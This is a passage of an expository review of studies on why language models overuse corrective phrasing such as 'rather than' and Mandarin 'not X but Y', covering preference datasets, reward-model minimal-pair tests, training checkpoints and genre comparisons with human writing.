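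Even if the lack of editing amplifies the use of stock figures, it can't explain much of the recent increase. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol reason before they answer, which gives them room to plan their wording, yet they use "rather than" far more than GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first.

| Explanation | When the figure should become more common |
|---|---|
| Models copy promotional prose | Pretraining |
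| Models copy older models | Mainly supervised fine-tuning |
| Raters like confidence or nuance | Preference tuning |
| Models try to appear calibrated | Preference tuning, especially if raters reward honesty |
| Correction helps to solve problems | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| Models can't edit what they have written | At no particular stage |

### Which answers raters choose

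If raters' tastes are responsible, answers with corrective phrases should win more often in the data that developers use for preference tuning. Zamaraeva and colleagues tested this in four public datasets. GPT-4 rated the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o rated the 270,000 in the Tülu 3 mixture. People rated the 7,000 pairs in HelpSteer2 and the 22,000 in HelpSteer3.

Longer answers tend to win, and they also have more room for any given phrase. The analysis therefore separates the two influences with a conditional logistic model:

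log odds that A beats B = b × (phrase in A − phrase in B) + c × (log length of A − log length of B)

"Phrase in A" is 1 if answer A contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The model estimates b and c from the data, and exp(b) is the odds ratio for the phrase. An odds ratio of 1 means the phrase makes no difference. If two answers are equally long and only one contains the phrase, that answer wins with probability (odds ratio) / (1 + odds ratio).

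| Phrase | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| not only … but | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| X, not Y | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| not X but Y | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| instead of | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The odds ratios for "rather than" imply that when two answers are equally long and only one uses the phrase, people choose that one 58% of the time in HelpSteer2 and 55% in HelpSteer3. GPT-4o chooses it 52% of the time, and GPT-4 shows no preference. The HelpSteer3 preference is as strong as the one in the earlier worked example, where it was enough to make a rare figure much more common under favourable assumptions.

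"Not only X but Y" is the only form that does well in all four datasets, with implied win rates of 53% to 59%. This fits Boggia's idea that raters reward emphasis. The human raters in HelpSteer3 also favour every form that rejects X, which fits Chakrabarty's idea about nuance, so the data do not show whether emphasis or nuance attracts people.

The AI judges, by contrast, were less likely to choose answers with "not X but Y", at least in these datasets. GPT-4o's odds ratio of 0.81 implies a win rate of 45%. This counts against the theory that the best-known chatbot figure persists because AI judges reward it in each new model. However, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old, and more recent judges may have different preferences, as *Not X, but When* found for the Mandarin equivalent.

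Raters' preferences also don't predict which phrases have spread. "Not only X but Y" has the most consistent support, yet its use in research papers rose by only about half between 2019 and 2026, while "rather than" rose sevenfold. Human raters liked "instead of" about as much as "rather than", but "instead of" became less common. The AI judges' preference against "instead of" might explain its decline, but they hardly favoured "rather than" either. The public datasets alone can't explain these changes, but commercial developers have their own preference data, which may be quite different, so raters could still be the cause.

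A more basic problem with the data is that raters chose between whole answers, so an answer that recommends "a soft brush rather than a wire one" may win because its advice is more specific. The analysis controls for length but not for accuracy, detail or tone. It also records only whether a phrase occurs, so it can't show whether raters tire of it when it is repeated.

### The same sentence with and without the clause

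To isolate the phrase, Zamaraeva and colleagues gave reward models minimal pairs. They took 424 sentences containing "rather than" from research papers and made two further versions of each, along the following lines:

- **Original:** "We report medians rather than means."
- **Neutral clause:** "We report medians for every language."
- **Clause deleted:** "We report medians."

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the neutral clauses, which contain no contrast and are within one word of the originals in length. Four reward models from the open Skywork-Reward-V2 family then scored each sentence as a chatbot's reply to a user who had supplied the preceding sentence of the paper and asked for the next one. The table shows the average differences in score and the share of sentences in which the difference was positive.

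| Reward model | Original minus deleted | Neutral minus deleted | Original minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 (89%) | 0.62 (76%) | 0.26 (71%) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 (84%) | 0.54 (73%) | 0.29 (67%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 (89%) | 0.91 (75%) | 0.63 (71%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 (76%) | 1.33 (64%) | 1.13 (70%) |

All four models scored the original clearly higher than the shortened sentence, but more than half of the difference in score came from having extra text. For the smallest model, a neutral clause accounted for 0.62 of the 0.88 points, or 70%. The share was 65% for Qwen3 1.7B, 59% for Qwen3 8B and 54% for the Llama model. Length may not explain all of this share, because a neutral clause also adds information.

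The remaining 30% to 46% comes from something about the "rather than" clause other than its length. A more positive tone doesn't explain it, because GPT-6 Sol rated the sentiment of all three versions as almost the same, and the preference for the original remained after controlling for the small differences. On the usual Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 0.26 would correspond to winning 56% of comparisons, and a lead of 1.13 to winning 76%.

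The original clause may score higher because it fits the sentence better, rather than because it contains a contrast. It expresses something the author wanted to say, while the neutral clause had to fill a gap of a set length. But if fit were the whole explanation, the advantage should be about as large in the 90 sentences from 2019. It was smaller for all four reward models, and statistically clear for only two. Something else about the more recent clauses apparently raises their scores, but with only one neutral version of each sentence, the test can't show whether it is their form or their content.

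Two annotators, A1 and A2, had labelled these sentences. With clause length held constant, three of the four reward models gave a larger bonus to clauses that annoyed A1 than to those A1 found legitimate. The bonuses did not clearly differ between clauses that annoyed A2 and those A2 found legitimate. The comparison includes only 40 sentences that annoyed A1 and 26 that annoyed A2, but it suggests how training could favour wording that bothers some readers.

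This experiment is better evidence of cause than the preference data, because only the clause changes. But it only shows an effect on the score, and no one trained a language model on these rewards to see whether it would use "rather than" more. All four reward models also come from one family, and each scored one sentence at a time, so it is unknown whether the twentieth "rather than" in a paper would still raise the score.

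### Telling models to be honest

UltraFeedback also allows a test of the theory that models use contrasts to appear calibrated. It contains 256,000 answers, each generated with a randomly chosen principle added to the model's instructions: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness, harmlessness or "verbalized calibration", which asks for an explicit level of confidence. UltraFeedback defines honesty as knowing what one does and doesn't know, and expressing uncertainty. Because the principles were assigned at random, any consistent difference in wording should be an effect of the instruction.

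Zamaraeva and colleagues predicted that the honesty instruction would make "rather than" more common. The table gives the odds ratio for using each phrase, relative to answers written under the helpfulness instruction.

| Phrase | Honesty | Stated confidence | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 1.15 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| not X but Y | 1.34 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| instead of | 1.13 | 0.79 | 1.07 |
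| not only … but | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

As predicted, models that were told to be honest corrected claims more and amplified them less, though the effects are modest. If 10% of the helpful answers contained each phrase, the honesty instruction would raise "rather than" to 11% and "not X but Y" to 13%, and lower "not only X but Y" to 7%.

However, models used all of these phrases less when they had to state their confidence. This could support the theory, because a model that can write "I am 70% sure" has less need to hint at uncertainty by rejecting a stronger claim. But it also shows that encouraging calibration doesn't always produce contrasts, and that the form of the request matters.

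The drop in "not only X but Y" may have little to do with honesty. The phrase was less common under the other three instructions than under helpfulness, so the helpfulness instruction may have raised its frequency. Without a group of answers that had no added instruction, the comparison can't show whether helpfulness raised it or the other instructions lowered it. The analysis also adjusts for answer length, which the instructions may have changed, so the results are slightly harder to interpret than those of a simple comparison of randomised groups.

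The bigger difficulty for the theory is its claim that honest-sounding wording earns reward. In both UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture, AI judges rated answers on four qualities, including honesty. If contrasts made answers seem honest to these judges, "not X but Y" should have helped an answer win, but in both datasets it was associated with losing. The HelpSteer3 results are compatible with human raters responding differently, but nobody has shown that they like the phrase because it sounds honest.

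The answers in this experiment came from 2023 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Llama 2, doing general tasks. Zamaraeva and colleagues counted phrases without checking which were disavowals. In the papers GPT-4o wrote for another part of their study, none of the 46 uses they classified was a disavowal. The older models in UltraFeedback may therefore have used "rather than" mostly for ordinary contrasts. Months of training towards honesty might also have a stronger effect than an instruction in a prompt, or no effect at all.

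### Three stages of one model

Comparing checkpoints of the same model is the most direct way to find the training stage responsible. Tülu 3 8B has public checkpoints taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Zamaraeva and colleagues had each checkpoint write papers from the same 100 titles and abstracts that they gave to Claude. The table covers the 91 papers that all three checkpoints wrote.

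| Writer | "Rather than" per 1,000 words, 2019 titles | "Rather than" per 1,000 words, 2026 titles |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.07 | 1.11 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| After DPO | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| After verifiable rewards | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Neither DPO nor verifiable rewards made the phrase more common overall, which counts against any theory that either method always produces the habit. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the habit comes from commercial developers' particular preference data and training goals. They call their evidence indirect and say a further test would need a model that has the habit and a known training history.

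The result is weaker evidence against the theories than it first appears. The counts are very small because the checkpoints wrote only about 1,300 to 1,700 words per paper, instead of the 6,400 requested. In all 100 first drafts, the phrase occurred 23 times after supervised fine-tuning, 21 times after DPO and 26 times at the end. The apparent fall from 0.44 to 0.22 could come from a couple of unusual papers.

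Tülu 3 is also a weak test of whether raters' tastes matter, because its preference data barely favour the phrase. By the amplification formula, an odds ratio of 1.09 would raise a share of 5% to only about 11% at a β of 0.1, and this sample could easily miss a change of that size. Tülu 3 is a weak test of Salvaggio's theory too, because the theory concerns models that learn to reason at length, and Tülu 3 had only a brief round of training with verifiable rewards. A fair test would need checkpoints from such a model.

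The results may also depend on the phrase and language studied. *Not X, but When* found that the Mandarin version of "not X but Y" became more common after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, even in Tülu 3.

A small pilot experiment by Boggia also shows that a model can learn which wording raters prefer without starting to write that way. He used DPO to train a model on 570 pairs in which the plainly worded answer was always preferred. The model learned to rank the training pairs correctly, but its use of emphatic corrections in new Italian texts rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. He did not run a significance test, so the rise may be noise.

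### Comparison with length and formatting

Researchers already knew that preference tuning rewards length and certain kinds of formatting. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite work that attributes much of the measured benefit of preference tuning to longer answers, and other work that found a preference for lists, bold text, links and emojis.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five such features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers into pairs that differed mainly in one feature. For each pair, they compared the choices of four reward models and three AI judges with the majority choice of three people. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.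 For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. Lists caused the least disagreement, about 15%, because people like them too.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The 55% and 58% for "rather than" in the HelpSteer datasets are closer to the figure for jargon than to the one for lists, but the comparison is rough because the figures for lists and jargon don't control for length.

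A weak preference among raters can still become a strong one in a reward model. On the rewritten pairs, people slightly disliked the five features on average (mean correlation with their choices −0.12), while a reward model clearly favoured them (+0.36). Something similar may have happened with "rather than", since the Skywork models scored the original higher than the neutral clause in 67% to 71% of sentences. No one has yet asked people to judge those sentences, which would show whether the reward models amplify a human preference or favour the phrase for other reasons.

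A preference for longer text may also encourage these figures directly. "X rather than Y" is longer than "X", and "not only X but Y" is longer than "X and Y". A reward model that generally scores longer text higher will therefore favour these forms even if it doesn't reward contrast. In the minimal pairs, a neutral clause of the same length received most of the bonus that a "rather than" clause did, which supports this explanation.

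If so, penalising length might reduce corrective phrasing, but *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that it can also cause new problems. In one experiment it describes, researchers trained a small Llama model using one of the same Skywork reward models and subtracted points for every extra token. The answers became shorter but overconfident, and the model got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, although its multiple-choice scores held steady. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. The paper also reviews 30 published methods for correcting such biases and finds that none has enough evidence to show that it removes the bias rather than moving it to another feature.

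Zamaraeva and colleagues expect the same problem if developers suppress "rather than" alone, because another form can replace it. When GPT-6 Sol revised its papers based on 2019 titles, "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 uses per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. But direct substitution seems uncommon, at least in Claude's revisions. Opus 5.5 removed "rather than" from 92 sentences and replaced it with another contrast in only 21 of them. Most of its additional "X, not Y" contrasts were in new sentences.

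## Mandarin "not X but Y" and whether the context calls for it

The English preference tests show whether raters and reward models favour a corrective phrase, but not whether they favour it more when the context gives a reason for it. *Not X, but When*, by Yihang Peng, Yi Jing and colleagues at Tsinghua and Fudan universities, examines that question for the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y").

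Peng and colleagues build on the linguist Dell Hymes, who in 1972 distinguished whether an expression is grammatically possible, whether it suits its context, and how often people use it. Density measures only the last of these, so it can't show whether a model that uses a construction often has good reason to, or whether a model that uses it as rarely as people do uses it in the right places.

### The decision tree

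To label a use, annotators read the whole answer and whatever context is available. They work out what X and Y are, whether anyone holds X, and what question the passage is trying to answer. They then go through six checks in order, stopping as soon as one settles the label:

1. Does the correction conflict with the facts or with the rest of the answer, or wrongly rule out X?
2. Does it attribute to someone a view they don't hold?
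3. Does it do some other specific damage, such as making a reference hard to follow or replacing the issue without justification?
4. Do X and Y make sense as a rejected option and its replacement?
5. Does anything in the context, apart from the contrast itself, give a reason to exclude X?
6. Does the correction help with a question that is still open?

A "yes" to any of the first three checks makes the use defective, and a "no" to any of the last three makes it optional, meaning correct but unneeded. A use that passes all six is substantive. Optional uses that fail the fifth check are unlicensed corrections, and those that fail the sixth are redundant corrections, which usually repeat a point the answer has already made.

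The paper's example is a chatbot telling a user with a slow computer that "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O", meaning that the disk is holding the machine back and the processor isn't. The same sentence can get three different labels:

| Context | Label |
|---|---|
| The user has said that upgrading the CPU didn't help | Substantive |
| Nothing has raised the CPU | Unlicensed |
| The answer has already ruled out the CPU | Redundant |

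X can be something nobody has said, as long as the context makes it a real possibility. In one answer from the study, a swimmer who has long struggled with injury gives a victory speech and says that what comes to mind is "not the moment I touched the wall" but all the early mornings of the past few years. This use is substantive because a new champion would naturally think of the finish, even though nobody had mentioned it, and the injury is a reason to look further back.

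Another answer says that the footballer Lionel Messi has his World Cup title not "because he finally won" but because of more than twenty years of effort that ended in redemption. Peng and colleagues label this use unlicensed, because nobody had reduced the title to winning and the sentence brings up the idea only to reject it. One could object that "he finally won" was the obvious story about Messi, just as the finish was the obvious memory for the swimmer. Whether the two cases differ depends on how much general knowledge an annotator counts as context.

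The label also depends on how generously the annotator reads the sentence. The savings answer is defective if it means that discipline plays no part in saving. But the tree allows a "reframing" reading, in which the answer only proposes a better way to think about saving and is merely unlicensed. Generous readings will tend to keep the number of defective uses low.

### How often models use the construction

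Peng and colleagues gave five commercial models 1,061 Chinese prompts from four public collections and got 5,285 valid answers. Their human reference text contains about 572,000 Chinese characters from online question-and-answer sites, exam solutions, student essays and role-played travel enquiries. They compared density on four kinds of task found in both sets: professional questions, general questions, Chinese-language understanding and writing.

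| Writer | Answers with the construction | Uses per 10,000 characters | Compared with human writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.5% | 8.68 | 9.2 times |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 34.2% | 6.75 | 7.2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.6% | 4.59 | 4.9 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.0% | 3.41 | 3.6 times |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 11.8% | 2.38 | 2.5 times |
| Human reference | – | 0.94 | – |

The share of answers in the second column is an average over the four prompt collections, so it is not directly comparable with the densities. On those collections, Qwen also has a slightly higher density than DeepSeek, so the models' ranking depends on the mix of tasks.

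The human density is based on only 38 uses. If these occurred independently, the true rate could be between about 0.67 and 1.30, and GLM's ratio between about 1.8 and 3.6. All five models would exceed the human rate anywhere in that range. The search program was also stricter with the models, counting their uses only if a comma came before *ershi*, which should understate the gap. But the human writers were answering different prompts, which may explain some of the gap.

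### How many of the uses are needed

Peng and colleagues applied the tree to 307 uses by the models and 33 by human writers, after excluding five human examples that quoted or discussed the construction.

| Label | Models (307 uses) | Human writers (33 uses) |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 45.9% | 63.6% |
| Optional: unlicensed | 24.1% | 12.1% |
| Optional: redundant | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| Optional: X and Y don't fit together | 0.7% | 0% |
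| Defective | 1.3% | 3.0% |

Of the models' uses, 52.8% are optional, meaning that the correction is unneeded, compared with a third of the human ones. Only four of the 307 are defective. Two conflict with the facts or the rest of the answer, and two attribute a view to someone who doesn't hold it.

The comparison with human writers is much less certain than the result for the models. By a simple test, the difference in substantive uses is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and it would vanish if six human uses changed from substantive to optional. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the models' uses and people audited its labels, but OpenAI's Codex labelled the human uses without an audit. If Codex was more lenient than Claude, that alone could explain the difference.

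People also find the categories hard to apply. Two annotators with a background in linguistics independently labelled the same 100 cases as substantive, optional or defective, and agreed on 77 of them. If they had chosen at random, in the proportions found for the models, they would have agreed on about 49. When they also had to identify which check a use failed, they agreed on 66.

Where the corrections appear in an answer gives some independent support for the categories. The median substantive correction comes about a third of the way through, the median unlicensed one just past the middle, and the median redundant one 86% of the way through. A phrase that signals a summary comes before a third of the redundant corrections but only 8% of the substantive ones. So models seem to produce many of the redundant corrections when they repeat their main point at the end of an answer.

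Combining the densities with the labels gives a rough estimate of what would remain if models dropped every optional use. If each label's share were the same for every model, substantive uses would have a density of 1.1 to 4.0 per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.6 for human writers. Optional uses would be about 4 to 15 times as dense as in human writing and would account for much of the excess, but models would also make more substantive uses than people do. However, the 307 uses are a selected sample, and Peng and colleagues warn against treating the shares as precise estimates for all answers.

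### Reward models and AI judges

To test whether preference tuning could encourage unneeded corrections, Peng and colleagues made two edited versions of each answer, one that reversed the order to "Y, not X" and one that kept only Y. Five reward models then scored all the versions.

For optional uses, three of the five (FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias) scored the original above the reversed version in 68% to 77% of cases, excluding ties. ArmoRM had a weaker preference for the original, and InternLM2 preferred the reversed version.

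A reward model might score the original higher simply because it reads better. To check this, the researchers had the language model HY3 score the versions on up to 24 general qualities and kept only pairs with identical scores. The next table shows how often each reward model scored the original higher in these pairs, again leaving out ties. It covers all types of use, and each figure is based on 41 to 57 pairs.

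| Reward model | Original beats "Y, not X" | Original beats Y alone |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 78% | 68% |
| Skywork | 73% | 69% |
| OffsetBias | 73% | 53% |
| ArmoRM | 55% | 69% |
| InternLM2 | 36% | 54% |

"Y, not X" is also a corrective framing, so the middle column shows only which order a reward model favours. The last column, where X is deleted, is more relevant to the overuse of contrasts, and a slightly different set of three models stands out there: FsfairX, Skywork and ArmoRM. But deleting X also shortens the answer and removes content. In the English minimal pairs, which included the same Skywork model, a neutral clause of equal length raised the score by more than half as much as "rather than" did. The Mandarin test has no such control, so some of the preference may be for longer text.

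Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also compared the versions, seeing each pair in both orders. Their verdicts were scored from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is a tie, 0.75 a weak preference for the original and 1 a strong one. For unlicensed corrections, Claude's average score for the original against Y alone was 0.630, about what it would be if Claude weakly preferred the original in half the comparisons and called the rest ties. GPT's average was 0.519, about what one weak preference for the original and 12 ties in every 13 comparisons would give.

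Neither judge's scores depended noticeably on whether the context called for the correction. If they had, the judges should have favoured the original more when the use was substantive. Across both judges and both edits, the average scores for substantive and unlicensed uses differed by at most 0.005, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The reward models as a group preferred the original over Y alone slightly more for substantive uses than for optional ones, by about 0.015 standard deviations of their scores.

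The swimmer and Messi answers illustrate this. Claude weakly preferred the original sentence in the swimmer answer to both edited versions. It also preferred the original Messi sentence to the reversed one, calling the original "slightly odd logically" but smooth and passionate to read. FsfairX and Skywork scored the original above the reversed version in both answers.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also done the first labelling of the uses, so it could identify an unlicensed correction when it had the tree to follow. When asked which version was better, however, it did not penalise an answer for containing one. The judging instructions mentioned relevance and concision, so such general criteria are apparently not enough to make a judge penalise unneeded contrasts.

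GPT-4o, by contrast, was less likely to choose English answers that contained "not X but Y". It is an older judge, and it compared separately written answers, whereas Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol compared edited versions of the same answer.

### Density across the training stages

Peng and colleagues gave the same prompts to 12 open checkpoints with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each of the five model families has a base checkpoint and an SFT checkpoint, and Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 also have a DPO checkpoint. The table shows how density changed at each training stage, in uses per 10,000 characters, including punctuation and spaces. Each comparison covers only prompts that both checkpoints answered.

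| Model family | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | – |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| MiMo | +0.131 | – |
| InternLM2 | +0.165 | – |

All seven changes are increases, and in both families with a DPO checkpoint, DPO added more than SFT did. If increases and decreases were equally likely, seven increases out of seven would occur by chance one time in 128. However, leaving out truncated answers turns OLMo 2's increase from base to SFT into a decrease, and at least six increases out of seven would occur by chance one time in 16. Much of MiMo's density comes from repetition within a few answers.

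The increases are small in absolute terms. DeepSeekMath's is one extra use in about 650,000 characters, which a handful of answers could produce. On the four tasks used for the human comparison, 10 of the 12 checkpoints use the figure fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, about half the human rate, and the highest rate is 1.41. The lowest rate among the five commercial models is 2.38. The training stages visible in these open models therefore don't bring the figure close to its frequency in commercial models.

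The preference data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 might explain why density rose after DPO. In both datasets, the construction appears in more chosen answers than rejected ones:

| Preference data | Pairs | Chosen answers with the construction | Rejected answers with the construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 271,958 | 86 | 75 |
| OLMo 2 | 376,910 | 253 | 200 |

The relative differences are 15% and 27%, but chance could easily account for the first, 86 against 75. The datasets also share most of Tülu 3's prompts, so the second is only partly independent confirmation. More importantly, both associations disappear after adjusting for answer length and the proportion of Chinese text. The odds ratio for being chosen is then 0.95 in Tülu 3 (95% interval 0.67 to 1.33) and 1.04 in OLMo 2 (0.84 to 1.29).

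The preference data are therefore weak evidence that the models learned this form from raters' preferences for it. DPO may have made answers longer or more essay-like in general, and corrective contrasts may have come with that style.

### Why the English result for Tülu 3 was different

Tülu 3 used the Mandarin construction more after DPO, but Zamaraeva and colleagues found no overall increase in its use of "rather than" in English. The studies differ in language, construction and task, and in both, the models used the construction being studied so rarely that chance strongly affects the results.

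The difference in construction makes the conflict more puzzling. In the English preference data for Tülu 3, raters slightly favoured "rather than" and were less likely to choose answers with "not X but Y". If the model had simply learned those preferences and applied them in Mandarin too, "rather than" should have become more common and the Mandarin form less common. Zamaraeva and colleagues also counted "X, not Y" in Tülu 3's papers and found at most 0.02 uses per 1,000 words at any stage. Nobody has published a count of English "not X but Y" for these checkpoints, which would be the closest comparison with the Mandarin result.

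The tasks may matter more. The English test asked for research papers, while the Mandarin prompts included speeches and commentary, which suit dramatic contrasts. A model might learn to use such contrasts in speeches without starting to use them in papers.

A model can also change how it uses a phrase without changing how often it uses it. Tülu 3 used "rather than" about as often after DPO as after SFT, but the average gap in how favourably it presented the two alternatives fell from 2.30 to 0.14 on the scale from the English study. A few papers may have produced this drop by chance, but it shows why Peng and colleagues want to measure function as well as frequency.

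Language alone doesn't explain the conflict, because preference tuning can also make such phrases rarer in Chinese. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) used DPO to train a 0.6-billion-parameter Chinese model on the choices of an AI judge, after checking that the judge could tell human writing from a model's. The combined frequency of two stock frames, "not X but Y" and "not only X but even more Y", was 0.203 after training on 89 pairs. It was zero in a later version trained on 240 pairs with an extra term to stop answers from becoming too short.

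The zero is weak evidence because the sample is small. Qian measured answer length on 32 prompts, where the later version's answers had a median of 156 characters, so they total about 5,000 characters. A writer who used "not X but Y" at the human rate would often not use it at all in a text of that length. Even so, the result illustrates that the effect of DPO depends on which answers the judge prefers.

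The Mandarin construction's rarity may be the biggest obstacle to learning anything from these comparisons. It appears in at most 161 of Tülu 3's 271,958 preference pairs, or about 0.06%. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested how many pairs it takes to teach a model a rare feature of style. They wanted a chatbot to use features of African American English or Singlish, a colloquial variety of English in Singapore, when the user did. They repeated OLMo 2 1B's DPO training from the same SFT checkpoint, adding pairs in which the preferred reply used the dialect and the rejected one used Standard English.

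Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect on dialect features that the new pairs did not cover. The model adopted such features more than in control runs only when 60,000 pairs were added, making up a third of the training data. Matching a user's dialect is harder to learn than using one construction more often, because the model must first identify the dialect. Still, if 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect, 161 are unlikely to have taught Tülu 3 much about "not X but Y".

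Kou and colleagues also used a more sensitive measure that doesn't depend on the model producing the rare feature itself. They took two replies with the same content and compared how much a training stage changed the probability of each. For a reply y, the change is

change(y) = (log P(y) after the stage − log P(y) before the stage) / number of tokens in y

If a sentence with a contrast has a larger change than the same sentence without it, the stage favoured the contrast, even if the model still rarely writes one. In the dialect study, replies became more standard for nearly everyone, but in all ten model families DPO favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish. Without an adjustment for how likely each reply already was, one family showed the opposite. Researchers could apply the measure to Tülu 3 using the minimal pairs that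 Zamaraeva and colleagues wrote for their reward-model test. That might reveal an effect of DPO on "rather than" that counting 20 or so uses would miss.

### A controlled retraining experiment

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that comparing released checkpoints can't show what caused a change, because many things differ between one stage and the next. They propose retraining a model under controlled conditions:

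1. Start every run from the same SFT checkpoint, and keep the sources of data, the prompts and the amount of training the same.
2. Change only the preference pairs that contain the construction, using edits that leave the rest of the answer alone.
3. Repeat the training with different random seeds.
4. Measure how many answers contain the construction, how often it recurs within an answer, and how many uses are substantive, unlicensed or redundant.

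For example, one DPO run could use the original pairs, and another could use the same pairs with "not X, but Y" reduced to Y. If density rose only in the first run, the construction's presence in the pairs would be the cause. If it rose equally in both, some other property of the preferred answers would be responsible.

The dialect experiment followed much the same plan, and its results suggest that editing 161 pairs here would probably have no measurable effect, so researchers would have to add many more. A positive result would then show that DPO can teach the construction, but not that the much smaller number of examples in the released data did so. Researchers would also need to repeat the runs. In the dialect experiment, with 60,000 added pairs, the increase over the controls varied almost fourfold between the four runs, from 0.023 to 0.090, on a scale where 1 means that the replies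 differed as much as the users' own dialects did.

The added pairs also led the model to use dialect features with people who had written in Standard English. Kou and colleagues therefore designed "calibrated" pairs, which reward dialect only as far as the user uses it and reward Standard English for everyone else. With these pairs, the model matched dialect users more closely and showed no detectable increase in dialect with other users. Pairs for "not X but Y" could follow the same principle. They would favour the sentence about the CPU when the user has already tried an upgrade, and a plain statement about the disk when the CPU hasn't come up.

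## Differences between genres, and ways to reduce the habit

A keynote speech can reasonably contain more contrasts than a hospital discharge summary, so a fair test of overuse has to compare texts of the same kind. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that a human baseline must match the text's register and purpose, since an encyclopedia article and a support conversation follow different norms. Two studies from 2026 made such comparisons, and both found that models use some figures less often than people do.

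### The Epanorthosis Index

Boggia compares models with human writers one genre at a time. His Epanorthosis Index for a genre is

index = density in the model's texts / density in human texts of the same genre

An index of 1 means the model uses the figure as often as people do, and an index of 2 means twice as often.

He asked three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) for short texts, using prompts that did not mention rhetoric. The human texts came from sources such as Wikipedia, Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. He split all the texts into windows of a few hundred words, and a program counted "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence form "Not X. Y". The table shows uses per 10,000 words. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large.

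| Genre | Human writers | Claude models | Index | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

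Only the results for speeches and informal answers reach the usual threshold for significance. The models used more stock figures than humans in speeches and fewer in informal answers. The two larger models account for the excess in speeches, with densities of 37 for Sonnet and 46 for Opus. Haiku, at 15, matched the human speakers.

The index of 0.9 for journalism is compatible with Druck's 12-fold figure for GPT-6 Astra's web articles, because Druck tested a different model and included "rather than", which Boggia's program doesn't count. The program also doesn't count "less X, more Y", the comparison Claude uses most.

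### Why the genre results are only suggestive

The samples are very small. The models' informal answers filled 21 windows of about 350 words each, so a density of 1.3 per 10,000 words amounts to a single use. Two more uses would have tripled the index.

Boggia also ran seven tests without correcting for their number. If models and people used the figure equally often in every genre, at least one of seven independent tests would reach p = 0.05 about 30% of the time, and two or more would about 4% of the time. A standard correction would lower the threshold to about 0.007, which neither result meets. The tests also treat windows as independent, although all 71 human windows for argumentative essays come from one book, John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*.

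Mill's book dates from 1859, and the human speeches are from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, by Jefferson, Lincoln, Theodore Roosevelt and others. Boggia suggests that the period's denser rhetoric may explain part of the gap between models and humans in speeches. But denser human rhetoric would narrow that gap, so the models might exceed modern speakers by even more.

The counting program is another weakness. Boggia did not validate the English version. He and a second annotator checked an Italian version against 206 passages they had labelled by hand, with only fair agreement (a kappa of 0.35). When the program flagged a correction, it was right 82% of the time in models' text but only 17% of the time in human text, because people mostly use the same words for ordinary contrasts.

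If the English program makes similar mistakes, false alarms inflate the human densities, and that alone would make the index too low by a factor of nearly five. But the Italian program also missed 48% of the real corrections, and missing more of them in human text than in AI text would make the index too high. There could therefore be a real difference in either direction even if the index is near 1.

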